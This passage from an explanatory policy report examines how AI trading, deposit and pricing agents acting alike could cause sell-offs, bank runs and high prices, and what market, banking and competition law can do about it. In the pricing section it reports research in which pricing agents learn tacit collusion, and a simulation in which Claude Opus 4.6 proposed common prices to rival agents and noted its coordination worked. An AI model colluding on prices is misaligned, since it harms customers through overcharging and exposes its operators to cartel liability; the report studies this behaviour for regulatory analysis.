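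Market-abuse law barely applied to most of this. The fund company's sale was a real hedge, and no regulator charged the company over it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could, which is also lawful. About 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

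In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. His program placed large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them away whenever the price approached, so other traders saw a large supply that was unlikely to trade. He did this on the day of the crash and many other days. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year's home confinement.

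The spoofing count cannot have concerned the crash, because Congress did not pass the spoofing provision until July 2010, two months later. Nor did the prosecutors have to prove that Sarao caused the crash, since both offences are based on deceit. The official report had explained the events without mentioning spoofing. If Sarao had not traded that day, there would still have been a very large sale in a thin market full of software that reacted to it.

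The crash is an imperfect precedent for correlated agents because it began with one enormous order from an identifiable seller, and the algorithms that reacted were not copies of one another. But as Kirilenko and colleagues describe it, it does show that lawful trades by unconnected programs can together cause a crash. A sell-off by 5,000 households would give investigators even less to work with, because there would be no large order to start from.

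### Duties on firms that use trading algorithms

After 2010, US and European regulators introduced rules to prevent trading software from disrupting markets. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have systems and controls that keep their trading from contributing to a disorderly market. These firms must also tell their regulator that they use algorithms to trade.

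Technical standards known as RTS 6 give the details:

- **Before use,** the firm tests each algorithm away from the live market. It must show that the algorithm behaves as intended and will not contribute to disorderly trading, including under stress.
- **During trading,** the firm blocks orders that are too large or too far from the market price. It monitors activity in real time and must be able to cancel all its open orders at once.
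- **Every year,** the firm reviews its systems. The review includes a test of whether they can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the past six months.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have automatic checks that reject orders above a customer's credit limit or outside set limits on price and size, and it must control these checks itself. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the next year because the checks the rule requires would have stopped the orders.

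Both sets of rules test one firm at a time, for practical reasons. A firm can inspect and switch off only its own software, and competitors keep their algorithms secret. An error such as Knight's also starts inside one firm, so it makes sense to stop it there. A correlated sell-off contains no such error. Every algorithm in it could pass its tests because the test environment leaves out other firms' algorithms or includes only crude imitations of them.

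The duty not to contribute to disorderly trading is the most likely basis for a wider test. AFM argues that firms should use the existing RTS 6 tests to check how their models behave when others react in the same way, and that supervisors should study the interactions between models as well as individual algorithms. A firm could run a scenario in which, say, a third of the market sells when its model does. But the firm would have to guess that share, and a regulator that fined it for guessing too low would be punishing it for something it could not have known. Supervisors could help by supplying a common scenario based on data from many firms.

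### Retail investors' own agents

These duties hardly reach the households in the example. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to cover what their agents do, since a computer decides whether, when and how much to trade with little human involvement. But Article 17 binds investment firms and certain members of trading venues, and a household is neither. A firm must vet and monitor clients who send orders directly to an exchange under the firm's trading code, but ordinary customers of a brokerage app do not normally have such access.

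In the US, the market access rule covers orders from retail agents once they reach an exchange. If a broker passes its orders to a wholesale trading firm, as retail brokers often do, the duty to check them falls on whichever firm sends them to the exchange. A $10,000 sale at the market price, by a customer who owns the fund, would pass every check. The rule doesn't limit how many customers may sell the same thing at once. A large broker might see sales building up among its own customers, but it also has a duty to execute their orders promptly and on good terms.

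On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage app, began letting retail customers connect their own AI agents to a separate account, at first only for shares and similar securities. It states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, and that customers bear all the risk of their orders. A later product page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, shows trade approvals switched on by default and lists agents that trade continuously as coming soon. As long as most customers leave approvals on, their agents cannot all sell within a minute. FMSB (2026), an industry standards body, reports that AI systems in wholesale markets did not yet deal with one another autonomously in early 2026.

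Robinhood's terms determine whether the company or its customer bears a loss, but they do not bind the SEC. LexBlog points out that a developer whose agent picks trades might count as an investment adviser, and that a firm which connects agents to the market might count as a broker. Either classification would bring the business inside the regulatory perimeter, the range of firms and activities a regulator may supervise. This would help customers whose agents serve them badly, but it would do less about herding, because an adviser owes its duty to each client separately, and selling first may have been best for each client in the example.

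### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026 House Democrats sent Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, 13 questions about such products (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Most of the questions concern the individual investor. The lawmakers ask, for example, whether a broker's duties change when the customer brings an outside agent, and when a developer must register. In question 11 they ask whether the SEC has evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or objectives will herd, and in question 13 whether its legal powers are sufficient or Congress needs to act.

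Foster and Sherman also urge the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which the agency withdrew in 2025. That proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, where software steers customers towards whatever profits the firm. It would not have covered the 5,000 households, because their agents had no such conflict.

The letter's signatories asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August, and the SEC appears not to have published one since. Little can be inferred from this about the SEC's view of the law, because the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer.

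The closest thing to an answer is a speech Atkins gave in May, before the letter, titled *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that errors could spread at "alarming speed" if an industry widely adopts the same tools. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime, and said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. As elmerdata.ai points out, this principle is hard to apply when a broker supplies the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects the two. The principle doesn't help with question 11, because each tool in a herd may have produced an acceptable outcome for its own user.

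### Proposals to change the rules on manipulation

One response is to define manipulation by its effects. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hamburg, proposes a "harm-centric" definition for EU law and several layers of criminal and administrative liability. It focuses mainly on software that learns to manipulate or collude without any human intending it. The proposal makes sense for that problem because a regulator could act on the harm without having to prove intent.

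A harm-based definition is less suited to the sell-off. Article 12 already covers effects without requiring intention, and the case under it failed because no single household caused the effect. A harm-based definition would therefore need a rule for adding up the conduct of strangers. Such a rule could make ordinary investors afraid to sell on bad news, although their selling is how the news gets into the price. It would also have penalised the AI traders in the simulations by Ross and colleagues, where the traders made the price more accurate by trading alike on good information.

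Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, would keep the existing offences and change how authorities enforce them. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises his proposals. The SEC and the Justice Department would seek heavier penalties from financial intermediaries for AI-related misconduct and be more lenient with those that had tried to prevent it. A "culpability score", borrowed from federal sentencing guidelines, would raise or lower the penalty. Critics of such regulation by enforcement object that firms cannot tell in advance what the law requires, and that similar violations may bring different penalties. Lin accepts that regulators would also have to publish clear guidance.

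Both the proposal and the objection apply only if somebody has committed a violation, so a culpability score cannot be applied to 5,000 lawful sales. Lin's suggestion that regulators run stress tests to see how firms would react to false AI-generated data is more relevant, because these tests do not require anyone to be at fault. They would help most with cases like one AFM recounts from April 2025, when an X account with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain within minutes.

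AFM suggests a new reading of Article 12 for such attacks, in which "any other behaviour" could cover someone who plants false information for trading models to find. This reading would not reach the owners of the agents that relied on the information, and it would not apply to an accurate report like the one in the example. AFM also proposes that every agent that can place orders have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it and for any further agents it creates. Investigators would then know whose agents had sold, which would help them if an agent had broken a rule.

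AFM does not claim these measures would be enough. In its report, it asks whether authorities need "additional possibilities to act" when interactions between models disrupt a market, and leaves the question open for discussion with the industry and other European regulators.

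## Deposits: bank runs started by customers' agents

Agents that act alike could do more damage to a bank than to a stock market. In a sell-off, falling share prices eventually attract buyers, which slows the decline. A bank deposit has no price that can fall, and the bank pays every withdrawal in full until it cannot pay at all.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Suppose a bank has 100 of deposits and 10 of its shareholders' money. It keeps 5 in cash, holds 15 in government bonds and has lent the other 90 to homeowners and businesses. Depositors can ask for their money at any time, but borrowers repay over years.

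If the bank had to sell its loans in a hurry, buyers might pay 30% less than they are worth. The loans would then bring in 63 and the bank could raise only 83 in total, so the last depositors to ask would not get all their money back. If depositors don't rush to withdraw, the borrowers repay and every depositor is safe. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that both outcomes can be self-fulfilling. A depositor who thinks the loans are good should still withdraw if she expects everyone else to.

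Deposit insurance removes this motive for most people. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but businesses often hold far more.

The law gives no one a claim against depositors who withdraw their money in a run. An ordinary deposit is a debt the bank has promised to pay on request, and the depositor needs no reason to withdraw it and owes the other depositors nothing. Telling an agent to make the withdrawal does not change this. The bank's managers may have broken rules by taking too much risk, but that would be a separate case against them.

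### Silicon Valley Bank

The fastest large run so far took place in March 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank in California. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, before customers could withdraw most of the $100 billion. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in the 2008 run on Washington Mutual.

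Many of the customers were start-ups funded by the same small set of venture capital funds, and fund managers advised them to withdraw their money. A few advisers read the same announcement and set off a large number of separate, lawful withdrawals. No AI agents were involved, but a widely used AI model could have the same effect without advisers having to contact customers.

### Phillips's argument

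Todd Phillips, a law professor at Georgia State University and former FDIC attorney, has made the fullest case that US law is unprepared for AI agents that act alike. In *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* (2024), he warned that most agents would run on models from a few providers, and that their similar reactions could lead to bank runs. He has since applied the argument to deposits in detail.

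Suppose many of a bank's uninsured depositors have told their agents to minimise the risk of loss, and the bank then publishes bad results. Each agent, acting only in its own user's interests, concludes that the money would be safer elsewhere and moves it. Phillips thinks an instruction to maximise interest could have the same result if a rival bank raised its rates. A software update could also set off withdrawals, even if nothing changed at either bank.

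Deposit brokers are in the business of placing other people's money in insured banks. Regulators have long worried about them for two reasons. Weak banks can use brokers to attract insured money at high rates and take risks with it, leaving the insurance fund to cover any losses. Brokered money is also "hot": brokers move it as soon as another bank pays more. Congress responded by restricting which banks may accept brokered deposits. It gave the banking agencies no power over the brokers themselves, whereas the SEC and CFTC regulate securities and futures brokers directly.

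Phillips says this worked well enough because banks knew when they were dealing with a broker, who typically pooled many customers' money in one account. An agent works from the customer's own account, so the bank may not know the agent exists. The agent may also fall outside the legal definition of a broker, which excludes anyone whose "primary purpose" is not placing funds with banks. A general-purpose assistant that also books restaurants and pays bills could qualify for this exclusion. Even if regulators identified a dangerous agent, they would have no authority over the company behind it.

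Some officials share the concern about speed. Illinois Democratic Representative Bill Foster told the heads of the US banking agencies on 4 June 2026, "I don't think that we are prepared for an agentic AI bank run." Banking Dive reports that he thought Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds if its customers had had agents. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* reports that the economist Simon Johnson gave lawmakers a similar estimate but said the exact effects were uncertain. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, warned that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. These are predictions, and there is no known case of agents starting a run.

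### How much money one model could move

The size of the first wave depends on four numbers:

**Money leaving = deposits × uninsured share × share managed by agents × share of those agents on one model**

Suppose that 60 of the example bank's 100 deposits are uninsured, that agents manage half of the uninsured money, and that one model runs the agents for 40% of that half. If all the agents on that model withdraw the money they manage, the bank loses 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 in deposits within minutes. It has 5 in cash and must raise the other 7 from its bonds almost at once.

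Banking rules do prepare for outflows, but over a longer period. The liquidity coverage ratio, which applies to the largest US banks, requires enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It assumes that a bank will lose 3% of stable, fully insured household deposits, 10% of other household deposits and, in general, 40% of uninsured deposits from non-financial businesses. If households hold all the insured money and half of the uninsured money, and businesses hold the rest, the assumed outflow is:

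**(40 × 3%) + (30 × 10%) + (30 × 40%) = 1.2 + 3 + 12 = 16.2**

The bank passes because its 20 in cash and bonds exceeds the assumed 30-day outflow of 16.2. The agents withdraw 12, which is less than that total, but they do it in minutes. At the assumed average of 0.54 a day, it would take about 22 days. If households held all the uninsured money, the assumed outflow would be only 7.2, and the agents' withdrawals would exceed the total for the month.

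The result changes a good deal with the model's share:

| Share of agents on the model | Money leaving | Shortfall if the bank has only its cash (5) | Shortfall if it can also use its bonds (20 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | none | none |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.5 | none |
| 40% | 12 | 7 | none |
| 70% | 21 | 16 | 1 |
| 100% | 30 | 25 | 10 |

The cash runs out once the model's share of agents passes about 17%, and the bonds once it passes about 67%. Phillips expects only three or four large models on the market, so at least 25% of agents would respond alike. He argues that losing 25% of its depositors at once would make a bank insolvent. This treats 25% of agents as 25% of depositors, but in the example a model with 25% of the agents moves only 7.5% of the deposits. A bank that has run out of cash may also still be solvent, because it may own good loans and be able to borrow against them.

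But the table counts only the first wave of withdrawals. Agents on other models hold another 18 of uninsured deposits at the bank, and they may notice that 12 has just been withdrawn. If they withdraw too, the total reaches 30 and the bank is 10 short even after using all its bonds. Customers who manage their own money hold the remaining 30 of uninsured deposits, and they would then have good reason to leave too. A model with a modest market share could therefore start a run even if withdrawals by its own agents were too small to exhaust the bank's funds.

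A model's market share also doesn't reliably predict how many agents will pull deposits from a bank together. In the experiments described earlier, copies of one model sometimes disagreed, and capable models from different companies often agreed.

### What would slow the money down

In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Meta's Muse or another agent will sweep up everyone's deposits any time soon.

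An agent can move money only to an existing account, and US banks must check a customer's identity before opening one. Someone with a single bank account can't move their deposits to another bank in minutes unless the agent can complete those checks. The checks protect banks less against sudden withdrawals by companies, which often already have accounts at several banks.

Payment systems also limit how quickly money can leave a bank. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, has closed at weekends, and ordinary bank transfers in the US move in batches. But the two instant-payment networks, RTP and FedNow, run around the clock and allow up to $10 million per transfer. Banks can set much lower limits for their own customers, and some have joined these networks only to receive money. These are commercial choices, and a bank that makes payments slow will lose customers to one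 that doesn't. The Federal Reserve is also expanding Fedwire's hours, according to a bulletin from SDBA, a bankers' association. Overnight and weekend closures can't save a failing bank, but they do give regulators time to find a solution.

Deposit insurance may do more to prevent runs as agents improve. A competent agent told to avoid losses would spread large balances across several banks before any bad news, keeping each below the insurance limit, and would then have little reason to run. Banks already offer a similar service through reciprocal deposit networks, which divide a large deposit among many banks and send the original bank an equal amount of other customers' money. According to Davis Polk's *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits*, a rule in force since 1 September 2026 lets banks take more of this money without counting it as brokered. If agents or networks cut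 the uninsured share in the example from 60 to 30, the first wave would halve to 6.

Differences in customers' instructions can also reduce the number who leave at once. If only half the customers on the popular model have told their agents to avoid losses, and the others want the best interest rate or just prompt bill payments, bad news again causes 6 customers to leave instead of 12. Customers who set different limits for the same kind of loss would withdraw at different times, but those who keep an agent's default settings would still leave together.

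### Whether a search for interest can start a run

Phillips's most original claim is that agents could bring down a healthy bank by looking for better rates. Past runs offer little support for this. A study he cites, by the economists Correia, Luck and Verner, examined more than 5,000 bank failures and found that most of the banks were insolvent. Other research he cites finds that depositors are more likely to leave distressed banks, and that uninsured depositors are more likely to run than insured ones. This suggests that people have run mainly for safety. Phillips accepts the evidence but thinks agents could change the pattern, because they can compare rates without getting tired.

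When depositors fear that a bank will fail, each withdrawal makes staying more dangerous and gives others more reason to leave. A search for higher interest tends to slow down instead. Withdrawals don't change the old bank's rate, and that bank can raise its rate to keep its remaining deposits. Someone who moves a day late loses a day's extra interest rather than the deposit. The new bank may also soon cut its rate because it has more money than it can use.

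This correction may come too late if agents move before either bank can change its rates. Deposit insurance doesn't help, because insured customers want higher interest as much as anyone. If agents managed 50 of the example bank's 100 in deposits and one model ran 40% of that half, a better offer elsewhere could pull out 20, which is all the bank has in cash and bonds. The bank might have to sell assets at a loss, which would give its uninsured depositors a reason to be afraid. Agents seeking higher interest could therefore start a run, but it would probably become a full run only if depositors also grew afraid. The more common result may be slower and less dramatic, with banks having to pay more for deposits that used to be cheap.

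### Whether an agent's provider is a deposit broker

Phillips's point about the "primary purpose" exclusion is weaker under the FDIC's detailed rule than under the statute. eCFR's *§ 337.6 Brokered deposits* gives the text in force on 8 July 2026. A company facilitates the placement of deposits if, as part of its business with customers who have deposits at more than one bank, it does any of the following:

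- it has legal authority to close a customer's account or move the money to another bank
- it helps to negotiate or set the account's rates, fees or terms
- it matches customers with banks, using information about what both sides want

A company that runs a savings agent with standing permission to switch banks seems to meet the first description. It could claim that placing deposits is not its primary purpose, but only if its business fits a listed exception or the FDIC approves its application. One exception covers a business line that keeps less than 25% of its customers' assets in banks, and another covers accounts that pay no interest or other reward. An investment app whose customers mostly own shares might qualify under the 25% test. A service that looks for the best savings rate would probably fail both tests. Offering other services, such as restaurant bookings, would not easily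 change that, because the FDIC looks at each business line separately.

The definition of a deposit broker leaves a different gap because it applies to a person who acts for third parties. A customer who buys access to a model and sets up her own agent is moving her own money, and the model provider may have no authority over her account, so nobody is clearly a deposit broker. The same is true if an app only recommends a bank and does not know how much money the banks are looking for.

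The FDIC tried to widen the definition. FDIC (2024) proposed replacing the matching test with a broader one and considering a third party's intent in placing customers' money. That could have made it easier to cover agents whose job is to find higher interest. The agency withdrew the proposal on 14 March 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FDIC shelves brokered deposit and big bank rules* (2025). Its more recent work in this area concerns other arrangements, such as custodial deposits, which a third party holds at a bank for the owners of the money. The FDIC's board approved a proposed rule on custodial deposits on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026).

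Whether agents count as brokers matters less than the debate about definitions implies, because the limits on brokered deposits apply when a bank accepts money, not when customers withdraw it in a run. Under the FDIC rule, a well-capitalised bank may accept unlimited brokered deposits, an adequately capitalised bank needs a waiver, and an undercapitalised bank may not accept any. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until the week it failed. The statute also lets the FDIC impose further restrictions on any bank's acceptance of brokered deposits, as OpenJurist's *12 USC 1831f* shows, so the agency has more power than Phillips's account suggests. But if a customer opened an account herself five years ago and connects an agent to it today, it is doubtful that the bank obtained her deposit through a broker at all.

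### What a bank can see

Phillips wrote that a bank sees only that a customer has connected an account to an outside service, and that the service has requested a payment. The bank may not know whether the service is a budgeting app or an agent with permission to empty the account. This is now only partly true. Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, reported in October that some agents had become visible to banks. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that some had attempted transactions that breached bank policy.

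Detecting an agent does not tell a bank what the agent will do. In his November speech, Barr said banks could not verify every agent's identity, whether the customer had given it permission, or whether it was following the customer's instructions, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in June said banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. To estimate its exposure to a run, a bank would also need to know which model each agent uses, how much money it controls and what would make it withdraw that money, none of which a fraud check on a single login reveals.

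### Making banks hold more cash

Phillips considers this the most plausible option under existing law. Regulators would require banks to hold safe, easily sold assets, such as central bank reserves and Treasury debt, against accounts that outside software can access. This is a liquidity requirement, although he describes it as a change to capital rules. Capital absorbs losses but does not by itself provide cash on the day of a run.

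To back all 30 of its agent-managed uninsured deposits with cash and Treasury debt, the example bank would have to raise its holdings of these assets from 20 to 30 and cut its lending from 90 to 80. These assets earn less than loans, so its profits would fall too. Phillips expects small community banks to suffer most, along with the small businesses that borrow from them. If the bank can't tell agents from budgeting apps, the requirement would apply to every connected account, including those linked only to budgeting apps.

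The FDIC has considered a cheaper alternative, which is to let banks count towards their liquidity some of what they could borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility. Ni (2026), in *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*, reports that the agency's chair, Travis Hill, said Silicon Valley Bank had shown that banks can't always sell securities fast enough. Hill also admitted that nobody has solved the problem of stigma. Banks avoid the window because using it can look like a sign of trouble, and an agent that watches for such signs might react to the borrowing.

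### Slowing withdrawals

A withdrawal gate limits how much money can leave when requests are unusually high. US banks already have a crude version for many savings accounts, whose terms let the bank require seven days' notice before a withdrawal. Banks rarely use this right because doing so would show everyone that they are short of cash.

Gates would give a bank time to borrow or sell assets, but they also give depositors a reason to leave before the gate closes. Phillips acknowledges this, citing research by Cipriani and colleagues. Agents could make the problem worse because they can read the terms of every account and calculate when a gate is likely to close. A gate that closes automatically at a published level would be the easiest to anticipate. One that depends on a regulator's judgement would be harder to predict, but the regulator might have only minutes to decide.

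Phillips also mentions a ban on interest for accounts connected to outside software, which would push customers towards savings accounts with withdrawal limits. The ban would slow a run but not prevent one, and customers who connect an account only to use a budgeting app would earn no interest on it.

### Labelling connections

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of financial firms, could require each connection to an account to list the software's permissions. A bank could then distinguish an app that only reads balances from an agent that can move the whole deposit. Phillips notes that the customer might change these permissions at any time, and that litigation over the CFPB's first rule on access to financial data makes a second rule legally uncertain.

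Some agents may also avoid the official connection and log in through the bank's website as if they were the customer, and a label would miss them. A label also doesn't keep any money in the bank, so its main value would be to make other measures more accurate. The liquidity charge in the example could then apply only to the 30 that agents control, and not to other connected accounts.

### Giving the FDIC power over agents

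Phillips would prefer Congress to let the FDIC, or all the federal banking agencies, regulate agents that act as deposit brokers. The regulator could require agents to identify themselves to banks, stop them from moving money to or from weakly capitalised banks, or limit how fast they withdraw it. Congress could also ban agents from moving deposits between banks and leave customers to do it themselves.

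Congress set a modest precedent in 1991 when it passed a section of law on notification and recordkeeping by deposit brokers, which it repealed in 2000, according to govinfo, the US government's online archive of official documents. If companies that run agents had a similar duty, regulators would at least know who they are and how much money they manage.

The stronger powers are harder to justify. Stopping agents from taking money out of a weak bank would trap the customers who use them, while everyone else could still leave. A speed limit on agents would have a similar effect, because customers could switch off the agent and make the transfer by hand. It might still be worth having if most people are asleep or busy when the run begins. The FDIC would also have to decide whom to regulate when a customer runs the software on her own computer, perhaps with a freely available model from abroad.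 (Phillips also raises designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US regulators, but doubts that the law allows it.)

### Real-time reporting to the Federal Reserve

Foster told Banking Dive that only the Federal Reserve's discount window can stop a run on a medium-sized bank, and that the Fed can't rely on financial reports that are three months old. He wants the Fed to see in real time which assets each bank could pledge for a loan, even if the run starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

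Large banks already have their own such software, but small ones don't. Foster proposes a free, open-source set of programs, designated by the federal government, to handle a bank's accounts, compliance and reporting. He thinks AI coding agents could write a first version, and wants to challenge industry and open-source groups to produce a reference version within six months to a year. The banking agencies would also have to standardise their definitions. They are slowly implementing a law on common data formats, but two banks can use the same format and still define a troubled loan differently.

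The example shows why this could matter more than the other remedies. Suppose the Federal Reserve would lend 60 for every 100 of loans that the bank pledges. The bank could then borrow 54 against its 90 of loans. With its 20 in cash and bonds, that would be enough to repay all 60 of its uninsured deposits without selling any loans at a loss. The bank could do this whether or not the depositors had used agents, and regardless of which model the agents ran on or why the depositors left.

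But a dashboard only shows what the bank could pledge. To borrow, the bank must also have signed the lending documents, had its loans valued beforehand, and be willing to borrow despite the stigma. Someone at the Federal Reserve must be able to approve the loan and send the money at that hour. If the bank's loans are bad, lending against them at their old value would put public money at risk and let the quickest depositors withdraw at the expense of the rest. Real-time reporting would therefore help most when the agents are wrong about the bank.

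## Prices: competition law when sellers' software never agrees

Sellers whose software keeps prices high can overcharge their customers for years, whereas a market crash or a bank run is usually over in days. Competition law is meant to prevent such overcharging, but its central rule applies only to sellers who have agreed with one another.

### What the law bans, and why it stops there

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Rivals who agree to fix prices break it whether or not prices rise. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their actual effect on competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without quite reaching an agreement. UK law has almost the same rule.

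Neither provision bans tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices higher by reacting to one another, without an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1975 that firms must decide their prices independently but may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do. US courts take the same view of what they call conscious parallelism, mainly for a practical reason. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its rivals' likely reactions. Courts did not adopt the legal scholar Richard Posner's 1969 argument that they could punish tacit collusion because each seller is free to undercut the others and chooses not to.

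The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a wider power, separate from its authority over unfair treatment of consumers. Section 5 of its founding statute lets it stop "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. The FTC has used Section 5 against firms that invited a rival to fix prices and got no answer, but it has had less success against tacit collusion. In 1983 it ordered makers of a lead additive for petrol to stop practices that made it easier to keep their prices aligned, such as announcing price rises well in advance. An appeals court threw out the order the next year in *du Pont v. FTC*, usually known as the *Ethyl* case, holding that without an agreement the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason.

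The FTC claimed broader reach in a 2022 policy statement, but the statement does not bind courts. A seller who tells an agent to maximise profit has an ordinary business reason for doing so. The FTC would have a better case against a seller who knew its agent punished rivals for cutting prices and kept using it for that purpose.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two petrol stations face each other, and each lets its own AI agent set the pump price. If both charge the competitive price, each earns $600 a day. If both charge ten cents more, each earns $1,000. If one charges the competitive price while the other charges ten cents more, the cheaper station takes most of the customers and earns $1,500.

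The cut earns the station an extra $500 on the first day. If the other station then matches it, each earns $600 a day, which is $400 less than if the first station had left its price alone, so two days of matched prices more than wipe out the gain. If the price war never ends, the cut is unprofitable as long as the station values a dollar tomorrow at more than (1,500 − 1,000) / (1,500 − 600), or about 56 cents today.

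Software makes the high price easier to sustain because it reacts quickly. If the rival's agent matches the cut within an hour, and customers arrive evenly around the clock, the station that cut its price gains only about $21 before the punishment begins. The agents don't have to communicate, since each can read the other station's prices.

### Programs that learn to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that software can learn this behaviour by itself. Two programs selling similar products used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the mutual fund experiment described earlier. Each chose among 15 prices based on the prices both had charged in the previous period. Although nobody programmed them to cooperate, they typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopolist owning both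 sellers could have made.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both returned to the high price over the next few periods. The forced cut nearly always lost money for the program that made it. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar test on programs built with neural networks, and these programs also responded to a price cut by lowering their prices.

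The obvious practical objection was that the programs learned too slowly. Calvano's needed about 850,000 periods on average in the main experiment, or nearly a century at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer learning method that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years at the same pace. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could still have gained by undercutting.

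High prices can also arise without any punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that programs that learn independently can become statistically linked, because each program's results depend on what the other is trying at the time. This can sustain cooperation even between simple programs that do not plan ahead, and a regulator who looked only for punishment would miss it.

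### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar market with language models, which need no training period. In each run, two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a machine. The agents could not exchange messages.

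The product cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged 1.92. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version added that lower prices usually sell more, and agents given it charged about 1.69 on average. The other only repeated the emphasis on profit, and agents given it charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price.

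In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, a better model. The average price was still 22% above the competitive price, at 1.79, which is 71% of the way to the monopoly price. The agents' profits rose by less, to 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars was part of the cause. They returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. The effects were real but small. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

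The evidence for punishment is weaker than in Calvano's experiment. When a competitor's price fell by 0.10, a profit-focused agent's next price fell by only about 0.01. Fish and colleagues also matched profit-focused agents against agents with the other instructions, which charged less and earned more, although both sides still charged more than the competitive price. A seller who noticed this would have a reason to change its agent's instructions, which might bring prices down over time.

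Agents that can send messages may go further and agree on prices. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the AI testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted that its coordination had worked. If real sellers' agents did this, the result would be close to an ordinary price-fixing agreement, and the dispute in court would be about whether the agents' owners had made it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so the firm is responsible for it. The case of the two petrol stations is harder because their agents made no agreement.

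### Traders that hold back

In financial markets, traders can collude tacitly by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth more than its price. Every purchase pushes the price up and reveals some of what they know. Together they make the most money if both buy slowly, but each would gain by buying faster than the other.

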